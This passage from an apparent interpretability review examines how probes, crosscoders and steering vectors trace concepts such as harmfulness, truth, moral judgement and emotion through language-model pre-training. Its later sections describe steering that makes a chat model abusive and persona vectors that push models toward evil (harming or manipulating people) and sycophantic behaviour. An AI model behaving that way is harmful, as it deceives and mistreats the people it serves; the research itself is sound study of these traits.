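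Next they tested the directions on prompts from datasets not used to train them. The harmful prompts came from MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless ones from several other sources. Some early checkpoints still scored unexpectedly well, and scores rose and fell during pre-training. Changing the datasets doesn't necessarily remove superficial differences between the two classes. If harmful prompts in most collections are short demands and harmless ones are longer tasks, a direction based on length or sentence form will also work on new collections.

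The most effective control paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version of it. Earlier researchers had made the harmless versions from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, by replacing each prompt's harmful content and keeping its structure. For example, a request for a guide to breaking into a house might become a request for a guide to painting one. On these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and the scores rose fairly steadily during training, roughly as one would expect if the model were learning the concept.

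The same researchers also paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their phrasing and sentence structure but keeping them harmless. When these paraphrases were used as the harmless class, the high early scores returned. The paraphrasing had made the two classes differ in form, so the direction could separate them even at checkpoints where the matched pairs had no usable difference. The cues available in an untrained model therefore include sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

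As a last check, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the training labels at random 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But individual results varied more at later checkpoints, so a single run on a well-trained model could give a high score by luck. They attribute this to the structure that hidden states acquire during training. If prompts fall into well-separated groups, a small accidental imbalance in the labels can produce a direction that lines up with one of the groupings.

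Comparisons between concept vectors have similar problems. In the finished model, the directions for drugs, financial crime and violence were closer to one another than to the direction for privacy. Much of this pattern was already present at step 0, so training does not explain all of it. If the vectors for fear and sadness were similar in a trained model, it would be worth checking whether they were also similar before training.

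### What the controls imply for truthfulness

These results don't show that the Amber probes relied on superficial cues. Maruyama and Pace took their two classes from separate datasets, whereas the true and false statements from TruthfulQA share the same questions. A word such as "knuckles" therefore appears in both classes and cannot separate them. The Amber scores also rise over the early checkpoints. If the probes had relied entirely on cues that survive in a random network, as the harmfulness directions apparently did, the scores could have been high from the start.

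True and false answers may still differ in form. True answers to questions about superstitions tend to deny something, as in "Nothing in particular happens", while false ones tend to make vivid claims. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting this difference. As the model's attention improves early in training, the last token's hidden state may carry more information about earlier words, which could also make a probe for negation or sentence form more accurate.

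Maruyama and Pace ran one test on truth, using true and false statements about cities. The probe's AUROC started well below its maximum and rose during pre-training, without the dips seen in the harmfulness curves. This counts against the idea that a probe for any concept will succeed in an untrained model. But they are cautious about treating the result as evidence that the model understands truth, because the AUROC rose quickly and they tested the direction only on statements from the same dataset. They also suspect that the difference from harmfulness comes more from the datasets than from the concepts.

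Neither study has established when truth becomes readable, because both test their truth probes only on sentences from the dataset the probes were trained on. Qian and colleagues have some independent support, since they made AmberChat more truthful by steering it with a vector from the middle of pre-training. The probes still need an experiment that includes both an untrained baseline and a test on a second dataset whose true and false statements match in form.

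### A moral distinction that passes a stricter test

A stricter test exists for a neighbouring concept. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps (about 76 billion tokens).

The first set of examples pairs sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaged over all 16 layers, probe accuracy passes 70% at step 1,000 and is about 94% by step 4,000. However, a classifier that only counts words, without a language model, reaches 86% on these sentences, so most of the probe's success could come from learning which words are bad.

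In the second set, no single word is enough to classify an example. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. The 200 pairs follow four patterns, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the role of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three patterns and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words.

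At the final checkpoint, these probes were 85% accurate on the pattern they had not seen, compared with 60% for the word-counting classifier. The probes scored 55% at initialisation, 67% by step 2,000 and 78% by step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000, after roughly 19 billion tokens. This is good evidence that pre-training forms a context-dependent distinction between better and worse actions. Both versions of the first sentence contain a lie, so the pair tests how the model judges a motive and doesn't show whether it represents dishonesty.

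A third set is closer to emotion. Its pairs contrast adjectives such as "excellent" and "terrible" in descriptions of food and other subjects, and the probe passes 70% accuracy at step 2,000. But approval of a meal is very different from fear or anger, and counting words alone gives 80% accuracy on these pairs.

Reblitz-Richardson warns against concluding that models learn moral words first, then sentiment, then moral context, because the order in which the probes succeed also matches how well word counts separate each dataset. A concept will seem to form earlier if its dataset has easier cues. Likewise, if fear seemed to form before honesty, the fear examples might have been easier to classify.

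### Fragility as a measure after accuracy levels off

Once a probe on the simple moral pairs is about 95% accurate, its accuracy has little room to rise. Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposes a second measure, fragility. After training a probe on ordinary hidden states, one adds random noise to the test states and increases it until the probe fails. The critical noise σ* is the smallest amount on a fixed scale that brings accuracy below 60%:

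σ* = min { σ : accuracy of the probe on h + ε is below 0.6 }, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The test adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the hidden state h, using σ values of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile.

Two probes with perfect accuracy can have different critical noise. The probe in the first section's worked example gave the honest cases scores of 2.5 and 1.5 and the dishonest ones −2.5 and −1.5. It would classify about 96% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 1, 74% at σ = 3 and 58% at σ = 10, so its critical noise is 10. If the scores had been only just above and below zero, the probe would have been just as accurate without noise, but its accuracy would have collapsed at a much lower σ.

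The example also shows a weakness of the measure. Suppose a later checkpoint had the same hidden states with every number doubled. A probe trained on these states would have margins of 5 and 3, and its accuracy would be 65% at σ = 10 and 55% at σ = 30. The critical noise would rise from 10 to 30, even though the later checkpoint represented the concept no better.

Reblitz-Richardson found that this happens in practice. In OLMo-2 1B, typical values in the late layers are about eight times as large as in the early ones, which made the late layers look far more robust. Dividing each layer's hidden states by their typical size removes the effect. It also changes the picture of what happens after accuracy levels off:

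| Step | Mean probe accuracy | Critical noise, raw | Critical noise, adjusted for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 | 15.0 |

The raw values suggest that the representation became much more fragile while accuracy stayed the same, but after adjusting for scale, fragility barely changed. Scale therefore seems to affect comparisons between checkpoints at a fixed layer, since the adjustment could hardly have removed a change over time unless the scale within layers had also changed. Reblitz-Richardson considers these comparisons safe and describes scale as a problem only for comparisons between layers. The adjusted result also differs from the compression finding in Amber, where dependence on the labels kept rising, although the two studies used different models, concepts and measures.

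Fragility does distinguish some models with similar probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained three copies further: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. The best probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. Adjusted for scale, the critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on declarations and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between the declarations and the stories barely excludes zero. Fragility may therefore help to compare models trained on different data, but it does not yet provide evidence that a concept grows more robust during pre-training after a probe can first read it.

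### Crosscoders and the order in which features form

All these probes require a researcher to choose a concept and write examples of it, but sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, a dictionary of directions called features, and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and try to describe what those texts have in common.

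Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used exam questions to train a feature dictionary on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, then applied it to 25 checkpoints from across training. Fewer than 3% of the labelled features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. In between, the active share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. These swings are hard to interpret because a dictionary trained on the finished model detects only directions that the finished model uses. An earlier checkpoint might have represented a concept such as chemistry in a different direction, which the dictionary would miss.

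A crosscoder solves this problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. It reads the hidden states hₜ that all the checkpoints t produce for the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state from that list:

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜf + bₜ

Here σ sets weak values to zero, and the crosscoder learns the matrices E and D and the constants b. Each feature has a column in every Dₜ. The column's direction is the feature's direction at checkpoint t, and its length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. Training penalises long columns for active features, so a column shrinks almost to zero at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help. If the column for a plural-noun feature had a length of 0.02 at step 512, 0.5 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 20,000, we could say that the feature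 began to form between the first two checkpoints, even if its direction changed later.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To test column length as a measure, they trained linear probes to detect when a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between column length and probe error.

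Some features exist in the randomly initialized network and fade during training. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Before then, the model's predictions improve mainly because it learns how common each token is and which tokens often follow others. Feature directions also change sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and turn more slowly afterwards. Most features, once formed, last for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

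To see whether simple features form first, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later in training, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order is clearer for feature types they could identify by rule. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appear mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

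Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) asked when features start to affect what a model does. They compared checkpoints of three models on subject–verb agreement, one each from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, all with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints.

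In Pythia, they applied this to checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the singular noun "woman" had its largest share at the first checkpoint (0.55, then 0.10 and 0.34). A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had its largest share at the second (0.02, 0.68, 0.30), and one for prepositions at the third (0.00, 0.01, 0.99). Features for grammatical classes replaced features for particular words and word fragments. The features kept changing after accuracy on the task had levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so a model can solve a task equally well at two checkpoints while using different features. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages gradually merged into features shared between languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

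Neither crosscoder study tests for honesty or emotion. Ge and colleagues link features to grammar, repeated sequences and the tracking of names, while Bayazit and colleagues cover only grammatical agreement. One of the most abstract features in Bayazit and colleagues' study responds to words for "boss" in several languages, and they suspect it stood out because the noun was common in their test sentences. If fear or dishonesty followed the general tendency, their features would form later than those for individual words, but a correlation of 0.31 is too weak to predict when any one concept forms. To find out directly, a researcher could run Dong and colleagues' emotion scenarios through a crosscoder, find the features that respond to fear, and see at which checkpoint those features' columns begin to grow.

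## When adding an emotion vector changes what the model says

Steering can show whether a checkpoint's distinction between fear and other emotions affects the text it writes, whereas a probe or a crosscoder can show only that the checkpoint makes the distinction. Dong and colleagues use two steering experiments, one on checkpoints of Amber and one on Pythia models of different sizes, to support their claim that emotion concepts form during pre-training. The emotion vector usually comes from a different model than the one they steer, so they first have to translate it.

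### Moving a vector from one model to another

Transplantation starts with an ordinary concept vector from the source model. Vectors made from only 20 sentences already worked well.

The next step is to fit a map between the two models' hidden states. Dong and colleagues run both models on 2,000 sentences from WikiSplit, a dataset built from Wikipedia's edit history. Suppose each row of a matrix X holds the source model's hidden state for a piece of text, and the same row of Y holds the target model's hidden state for that text. They look for the matrix F that makes the squared error as small as possible:

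F = arg min ‖XF − Y‖²

This is ordinary linear regression with many outputs, so it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of X is UΣVᵀ, then

F = VΣ⁻¹UᵀY

The two imaginary models in the first section represent the same contrast as (4, 3) and (−3, 4). Suppose one sentence gives the hidden state (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, and another sentence gives (0, 2) in the first and (−2, 0) in the second. The map that fits both sentences turns (x, y) into (−y, x). It also turns (4, 3) into (−3, 4), the second model's vector for the contrast, even though neither sentence involved that contrast.

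Dong and colleagues call the map affine, a term that usually implies an added constant, but their formula has none. A concept vector is a difference between hidden states, so any constant would cancel in the subtraction.

The number of sentences could matter more. A hidden state in a model of this size has about 4,096 numbers. If each sentence contributed only one hidden state, many different maps would fit the 2,000 examples perfectly. The formula would give the map with the smallest weights, which would remove any part of the concept vector outside the space spanned by those 2,000 hidden states. Using every token of each sentence would largely avoid this problem.

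Finally, they steered the target model by adding the mapped vector at each layer. Vectors mapped from LLaMA-7B changed the emotions that LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-65B named, and stronger steering had a larger effect. They also plotted LLaMA-13B's hidden states in two dimensions before and after adding the fear vector. The states for the other five emotions moved towards the original fear states. A badly mapped vector would also have moved the states, but not towards fear.

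Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, gives a reason to doubt that a successful translation shows both models have formed an abstract concept of fear. He used short stories about each of 171 emotions to extract vectors from six Gemma 2 models, then fitted linear maps between models on four-fifths of the emotions. For each pair of models, a held-out emotion's mapped vector was typically closer to that emotion's vector in the target model than to any of the other 170.

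Hollowell then repeated the test with vectors built only from the models' embedding tables, which assign a fixed vector to each token before any layer runs. Maps fitted on these vectors matched every held-out emotion correctly. Stories about fear share vocabulary, and a linear map can apparently match how two models encode that vocabulary. A vector can therefore translate well even if neither model's layers have processed the words. Hollowell fitted his maps on emotion vectors, whereas Dong and colleagues used general text, which is a harder test. Dong and colleagues also require the translated vector to change the target model's output, so their evidence depends heavily on how they measure that change.

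### What the naming score measures

In these experiments, Dong and colleagues count how often the model names the added emotion when the scene shows one of the other five emotions, so steering succeeds only when the model mislabels the scene. The same count without steering gives the model's ordinary false-positive rate.

This score makes it easy to see that the vector caused the answer, because the scene itself suggests a different one. But it tests a narrow kind of influence. The test prompts end with the same words as the extraction prompts, so the researchers add the vector at the same point where they extracted it, just before the model names an emotion. They also seem to test on the same scenes they used as negative examples during extraction. A high score shows that the vector can change the label, but the model might still describe the scene calmly if asked to continue the story.

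A vector might also produce the label directly. Hollowell converted each emotion vector into scores for all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and looked up the rank of the emotion's own name. In the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, the typical emotion word was already among the top 10,000 after the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it started near chance and entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23 of 46. So in at least some smaller models, an emotion vector points loosely towards its own name from the start, and adding it could raise that name's probability with little processing by later layers.

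The tokens that Dong and colleagues list suggest a less direct effect in their experiments. For all six emotions, the tokens whose probability the vector raised most consistently do not include the emotion's own name. The vectors do make the names of competing emotions less likely. The happiness vector lowers the probability of "anger" and "fear", and the sadness vector lowers the probability of "surprise", "anger" and "fear". When the score compares only the six emotion words, making the correct answer less likely can be enough for the added emotion to score highest.

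### Late vectors in early checkpoints of Amber

In their first experiment on how emotion concepts form, Dong and colleagues extracted emotion vectors from the final checkpoint of Amber and added them to earlier ones. They used vectors from the final checkpoint because earlier ones might have only rudimentary concepts. In checkpoints trained on more tokens, there were fewer false positives without steering and the vectors were more effective. The researchers concluded that emotion concepts form gradually, and that the amount of pre-training data must explain the differences because every checkpoint has the same architecture.

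The fall in false positives is evidence for the formation claim that doesn't depend on transplanting a vector. A model that ignored the scene, either by always answering "happiness" or by guessing at random, would have a false-positive rate of one in six (about 17%) averaged over the six emotions, because the frequencies of the six answers must add up to 100%. The average can fall below that only if the model's answers depend on the scene. A falling rate therefore suggests that the checkpoints were learning to recognise emotions.

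The growing effect of the vectors is harder to interpret, because two checkpoints may represent fear in different directions even if they share an architecture. If an early checkpoint has a working fear direction that differs from the final one, the final checkpoint's vector would fail on it even though the early checkpoint already represents fear.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy through the pre-training of OLMo-3. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If the fear direction changed as much in Amber, adding a late vector of length 1 to an early checkpoint's hidden state would shift it by only about 0.3 along that checkpoint's own fear direction. The remaining component, of length about 0.95, would be at right angles to that direction and could disrupt the output. However, the early trait vectors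 still steered finished models, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 need not prevent steering.

Refitting the map for each checkpoint could correct for this movement, just as the map in the example corrected for a rotation. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they refitted the map. Without refitting, it would also fail to correct for changes in hidden-state length. Even a refitted map might translate fear poorly, because it would be fitted to encyclopaedic sentences, which contain little emotion.

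Finally, the score requires the model to complete a labelling task from a few examples. An early checkpoint that hasn't learned to do this will score badly whatever direction it uses for fear. Measuring the effect as an improvement over the unsteered model also makes checkpoints harder to compare, because the baseline can differ between them. If steering makes both an early and a later checkpoint name fear in 60% of trials, the improvement is 43 percentage points for the early one if it started at 17%, and 57 points for the later one if it started at 3%.

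The Amber result is what we would expect if emotion concepts form gradually, but it doesn't establish when they form. If adding the final checkpoint's emotion vector to an early checkpoint has the intended effect, the early checkpoint can already use that direction. If it doesn't, the concept could be missing, its direction could have changed later in training, or the early checkpoint could be unable to do the task.

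### Transfers between small and large Pythia models

The second experiment uses fully trained Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues transplanted the emotion vectors from each model into all five and compared the average naming score with the unsteered score. Vectors from the two smallest models did not improve other models' scores, and these two models did not respond to vectors from other models. Most of the improvement came from transfers among the three larger models.

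All five models trained on the same text, so this experiment tests the effect of model size, not training time. It suggests that a model needs enough capacity, as well as enough text, to form a usable emotion direction.

The small models' failures as targets are weak evidence, because models of that size may be unable to label scenes. Their failures as sources are more informative. The 6.9-billion-parameter model could do the task and responded to vectors from other models, so when a vector from the smallest model had no effect on it, the problem must have been in the vector or the map. The map could be responsible because a small model's hidden states have fewer dimensions, so a linear map can send them into only a limited part of the larger model's space.

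Dong and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of three Pythia models using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours tend to stay together. The smallest model's states did not separate by emotion, and distinct groups appeared only at 410 million parameters. This matches the transfer results and makes it less likely that the map alone caused the failures. However, t-SNE can hide structure, and a linear probe might have found a difference that the plot missed.

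They report the improvements both in percentage points and as ratios to the unsteered score. The ratios call for caution because better models make fewer errors before steering. A steered score of 30% is double an unsteered score of 15% but ten times one of 3%. Percentage points are safer for comparing models of different abilities.

### Extracting a new vector at every checkpoint

Extracting the vector from the same checkpoint that one steers avoids the problem of moving directions. She, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Crystal in *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, using checkpoints 15,000 training steps apart. They first fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly on dialogue, because the base models didn't respond meaningfully to their prompts. When told "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!", one untuned checkpoint continued with an advertisement for a new album. After fine-tuning,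 it replied to the user but treated the insult as a compliment and thanked them for it.

They had GPT-4 write 1,500 short scenarios covering six emotions, and drew 256 pairs for each experiment. In each pair, one scenario matches the target emotion and the other matches a different one. The prompts name the emotions. For example, a prompt for anger introduces its scenario as an anger circumstance and ends with "The intensity of anger is:", while the other prompt in the pair might name sadness in both places. The resulting vector may therefore partly reflect the word "anger". Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by using scenarios that never name an emotion.

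She and colleagues record the last token's hidden state for both prompts, subtract one from the other and normalise the differences. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and use the first component as the concept vector. PCA can give a different answer from averaging. In the first section's example, the paired differences were (5, 3) and (3, 3), and their average was (4, 3). Standard PCA software first subtracts the average, which leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first component is (1, 0), the direction in which the pairs differ from each other. Without the subtraction, the first component is about (0.81, 0.58), which is almost parallel to (4, 3).

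She and her colleagues report that averaging can produce a similar pattern of scores, so the choice may not have mattered much. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of a component, so researchers have to choose it for each checkpoint. A vector with the wrong sign would steer the model away from anger.

They add the vector to the top ten of Crystal's 32 layers while the model replies, then ask ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the reply. For anger, the vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. If every step covers the same amount of text, that is after roughly 950 billion tokens. The checkpoints are about 7% of training apart, so the effect could have begun almost 100 billion tokens before the first checkpoint that showed it.

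Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and adding their vectors had only weak, inconclusive effects by the end of training. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before anger became steerable.

The hidden states changed over the same period. She and colleagues measured how closely each vector aligned with the hidden states of new examples by multiplying the two. Before 48% of training, the scores for anger looked like noise at every layer. After 68%, they were high in the upper layers, and alignment later spread to more of the network. Scores for Amber followed a similar pattern. In layer 28 of Crystal, the emotion vectors also changed direction suddenly near the point where each became steerable. The final anger vector would probably have failed if added to a checkpoint from before that change, which is the difficulty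 with the Amber experiment by Dong and colleagues.

### Why anger might become steerable so late

The 68% mark is surprisingly late compared with other results. Probes detect several distinctions early in pre-training, and trait vectors in OLMo-3 could steer untuned checkpoints within the first 0.22%. Crystal may have formed its emotion directions unusually slowly, or the late date could reflect how She and colleagues ran the experiment.

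The most serious concern is the steering strength. The paper's description of the method gives a strength of 40 for all experiments, but its discussion of limitations gives the best value as about 10 for Crystal and 3 for Amber. Either way, the experiments used the same strength for a model's early and late checkpoints, without adjusting for hidden-state length. That strength might have been too weak to have much effect at some checkpoints and strong enough to garble the text at others, and garbled text would also receive a low score for anger.

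In examples from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the final checkpoint, the result can depend sharply on the amount of steering. Each cell describes one reply to the same kind of message, with a strength of 40 at every steered layer.

| Layers steered | Happiness | Sadness | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Neutral | No example | Disappointed with the user |
| Top 7 | Neutral | Neutral | Abusive |
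| Top 11 | Effusive | Remorseful | No example |

The replies listed under anger are labeled "sadness", evidently by mistake. If the section heading is right, steering seven layers with the anger vector was enough to make the model abusive, while the happiness and sadness vectors had no visible effect at that setting. With more layers and a higher strength, the happiness vector made the model do little but repeat words such as "share" and "sunny".

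Testing at a fixed strength could therefore make emotions seem to become steerable late and in a particular order. Suppose the strength needed to produce anger fell steadily from 60 to 20 over training, while the strength needed for sadness fell from 100 to 45. In an experiment at a strength of 40, anger would become steerable halfway through training and sadness never would, even though both became easier to steer throughout.

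Trying several strengths at each checkpoint would show this. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a sweep on finished models, with strengths from 0.5% to 5% of the hidden state's length. It also reports that in SmolLM2-1.7B, vectors for 20 emotions had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 halfway up the network but 0.93 at the last layer, where information about the next token dominated. If Crystal is similar, the vectors that She and colleagues added at its highest layers would have differed little between emotions. However, they got their best results from the upper layers.

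ChatGPT's ratings are also relative to a reference reply. In every rating prompt, She and colleagues include CrystalChat's steered reply and tell ChatGPT to treat its intensity as 10. For anger, this reference is a long, fluent rant that tells the user to be ashamed. An early checkpoint's short or clumsy outburst might score low by comparison. Later checkpoints increasingly resemble the model that wrote the reference, so some of the rise in scores towards the end may reflect style. Because each emotion has its own reference, a 5 for sadness and a 5 for anger may not represent the same intensity.

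The user's message probably matters too. In the published examples, the user has just insulted the model, and an insult more naturally provokes anger than surprise or disgust.

Fine-tuning may also be a cause. It teaches the model to reply as a polite assistant, and the anger vector has to counteract that training to produce an angry reply. An early checkpoint might have an anger direction that would make a story angrier but is too weak to change an assistant's tone. The experiment therefore tests base models only indirectly, and its onset dates apply to checkpoints after some instruction training.

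The amount of fine-tuning is uncertain. She and colleagues say they used a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the settings they list (260 steps with four sequences of up to 512 tokens) would cover only about half a million. The fine-tuned checkpoints scored between 0 and 3 percentage points higher than the untuned ones on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, so the tuning changed their general knowledge little. The benchmark doesn't measure how the tuning affected their tone.

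A second experiment on the same checkpoints helps separate these explanations. In it, She and colleagues extracted vectors from questions joined to correct or incorrect answers, then tested whether adding them improved accuracy on four multiple-choice datasets. Steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, though on the two ARC datasets it helped only at the final checkpoint. Measuring accuracy doesn't require a judge or reference reply, and a polite tone shouldn't stop a model from choosing the right option. Since steering still became useful late in training, the judge and the polite tone are unlikely to fully explain the anger results.

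The fixed steering strength remains a plausible cause in both experiments. Early steering may have reduced accuracy because it was too strong, or because the vector was mostly noise. She and colleagues favour the noise explanation and warn that these vectors may not represent truthfulness itself.

### Expressing anger without being steerable towards it

The gap between prompted and steerable anger is better established than the 68% date. Both kinds of anger were measured on the same checkpoints after the same fine-tuning. If training the model to be polite suppressed steered anger, it should have suppressed prompted anger too, but the model expressed anger when asked. The gap could still be due to a poorly chosen steering strength, which would affect only steered anger.

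If the gap is real, a model can express an emotion without having a single direction for it. The model might first learn many separate associations, so that it continues a quarrel between drivers with one set of angry phrases and a letter of complaint with another. A prompt supplies the context that selects the right association. A concept vector has to work in every context, which requires the different cases of anger to share a direction.

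Suppose a checkpoint represented anger in traffic as (5, 0) and anger at an insult as (0, 5). The average, (2.5, 2.5), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which may be close enough to steer with. But if the checkpoint represented 100 kinds of anger, all at right angles, the average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. Adding the average might then hardly change the model's output, even if the model could write every kind of angry text.

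She and colleagues offer an explanation of this type, arguing that steering requires a concept to be linearly separable as well as present. They find that early in pre-training, the first principal component accounts for no more of the variation between paired examples than the next few components do, but its share grows as training continues. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 thesis on finished models, similarly reports that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples separate along the line between their averages.

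Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a different mismatch between expression and steerability. At each OLMo-3 checkpoint, they measured how often the model expressed a trait when prompted and how much steering increased it. Prompted expression generally improved during pre-training, but vectors from checkpoints that rarely expressed the trait when prompted could steer as strongly as vectors from later ones. Their method could not have detected steerability before expression, because they built each vector from replies that already showed the trait. They also found no long delay like the one in Crystal. For evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, steering worked at the first checkpoint that produced enough suitable replies to make a vector.

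## Whether directions from pre-training still work in aligned models

Alignment tuning could overwrite a concept that formed during pre-training. To test this, researchers extract a concept vector from a pre-training checkpoint, add it to the hidden states of the instruct model, and check whether the model's replies change as intended. The instruct model is a further-trained copy of the checkpoint, so this test doesn't need a map between the two models' hidden states, as a transfer between unrelated models would. If the activation claim is correct, the replies should change as intended.

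A successful transfer shows that the checkpoint already had a direction that the instruct model responds to, but not that the checkpoint used it for the same trait. For example, an early checkpoint might represent whether a text contains insults because this helps it predict the next word. Alignment tuning could later train the model to refuse requests when activation along that direction is strong. Adding the early vector would then make the instruct model refuse, even though the checkpoint it came from didn't refuse requests.

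If a vector extracted early in pre-training steers the instruct model only weakly, the early and late directions may overlap only in part. The strength of its effect can be judged against that of a vector extracted from the instruct model itself. If the early vector has no effect, the direction could have changed later in pre-training or during alignment tuning. Steering the finished base model with the same vector helps to distinguish these two explanations.

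### A truthfulness vector from halfway through Amber's training

Qian and colleagues ran the test on AmberChat, the version of Amber that had only supervised fine-tuning. They used the checkpoint halfway through pre-training, at about 630 billion tokens, to make a vector from true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They added it at every step while AmberChat answered questions not used to make the vector. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, so these scores are not comparable with MC1.

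| Measure | AmberChat | With the halfway vector | With AmberChat's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| TruthfulQA: informative | 94.8% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 60.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 25.9% | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 39.0% | 38.8% | 39.4% |
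| StereoSet (fairness) | 53.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| SST-2 with altered letters (robustness) | 57.6% | 52.3% | 53.7% |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 50.6% | 61.8% | 51.9% |
| ToxiGen: toxic output (lower is better) | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Steering made the model much more truthful, and refusals to answer do not explain the gain. Even if every uninformative answer was truthful, about 67% of the steered answers were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 39% without steering. Fine-tuning AmberChat on the true answers worked much less well, raising truthfulness to only 42.3% and cutting the ARC score to 43.2%.

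The halfway vector's lead over AmberChat's own vector is less certain. Even if the test used all 817 questions, the lead of 3.4 percentage points would be only about one and a half standard errors. Qian and colleagues also searched for a good layer and steering strength, so each score partly reflects chance. It is safer to conclude that the two vectors worked about equally well.

Steering lowered scores by one to three points on most tests of general ability. The losses on StereoSet and SST-2 look worse because the halfway vector brought AmberChat down to chance or near it. But both tests offer only two options, and AmberChat had not been far above chance before steering. The traits also conflict in the other direction. A halfway vector that Qian and colleagues made from StereoSet raised the fairness score to 58.0% but lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37%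 to 29%.

Among vectors from different stages of pre-training, those from checkpoints where a linear probe was more accurate tended to improve AmberChat more. This suggests that the probes and the vectors rely on the same information. It doesn't establish that the information is about truth, because a vector that made AmberChat deny things in a more sober tone could also raise its truthfulness score.

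The experiment shows that a useful direction existed by the middle of pre-training and survived supervised fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues did not steer Amber's other tuned model, AmberSafe, which had also been through DPO. They used it only for comparison.

### Persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues covered much more of training, including DPO and reinforcement learning. They followed the directions for four traits, which they call persona vectors, through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens into training to the finished base model. The traits were evil (trying to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

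Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from base models using paired descriptions of a fictional character, Alex. In one pair, the first description says he enjoys other people's suffering and the second says he is devoted to their wellbeing. Each prompt combines a description with the start of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the model continues the story.

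Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 continuations per trait. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept those that scored above 50 on both. To compute the vector, they averaged the hidden states over the generated words, then subtracted the average for the opposite character.

Each vector was tested by adding it at one layer, halfway up the network for most traits, while the same checkpoint wrote ten continuations of each of 20 new situations. The situations came without a character description. The effect is the rise in the average trait score over that of the unsteered checkpoint.

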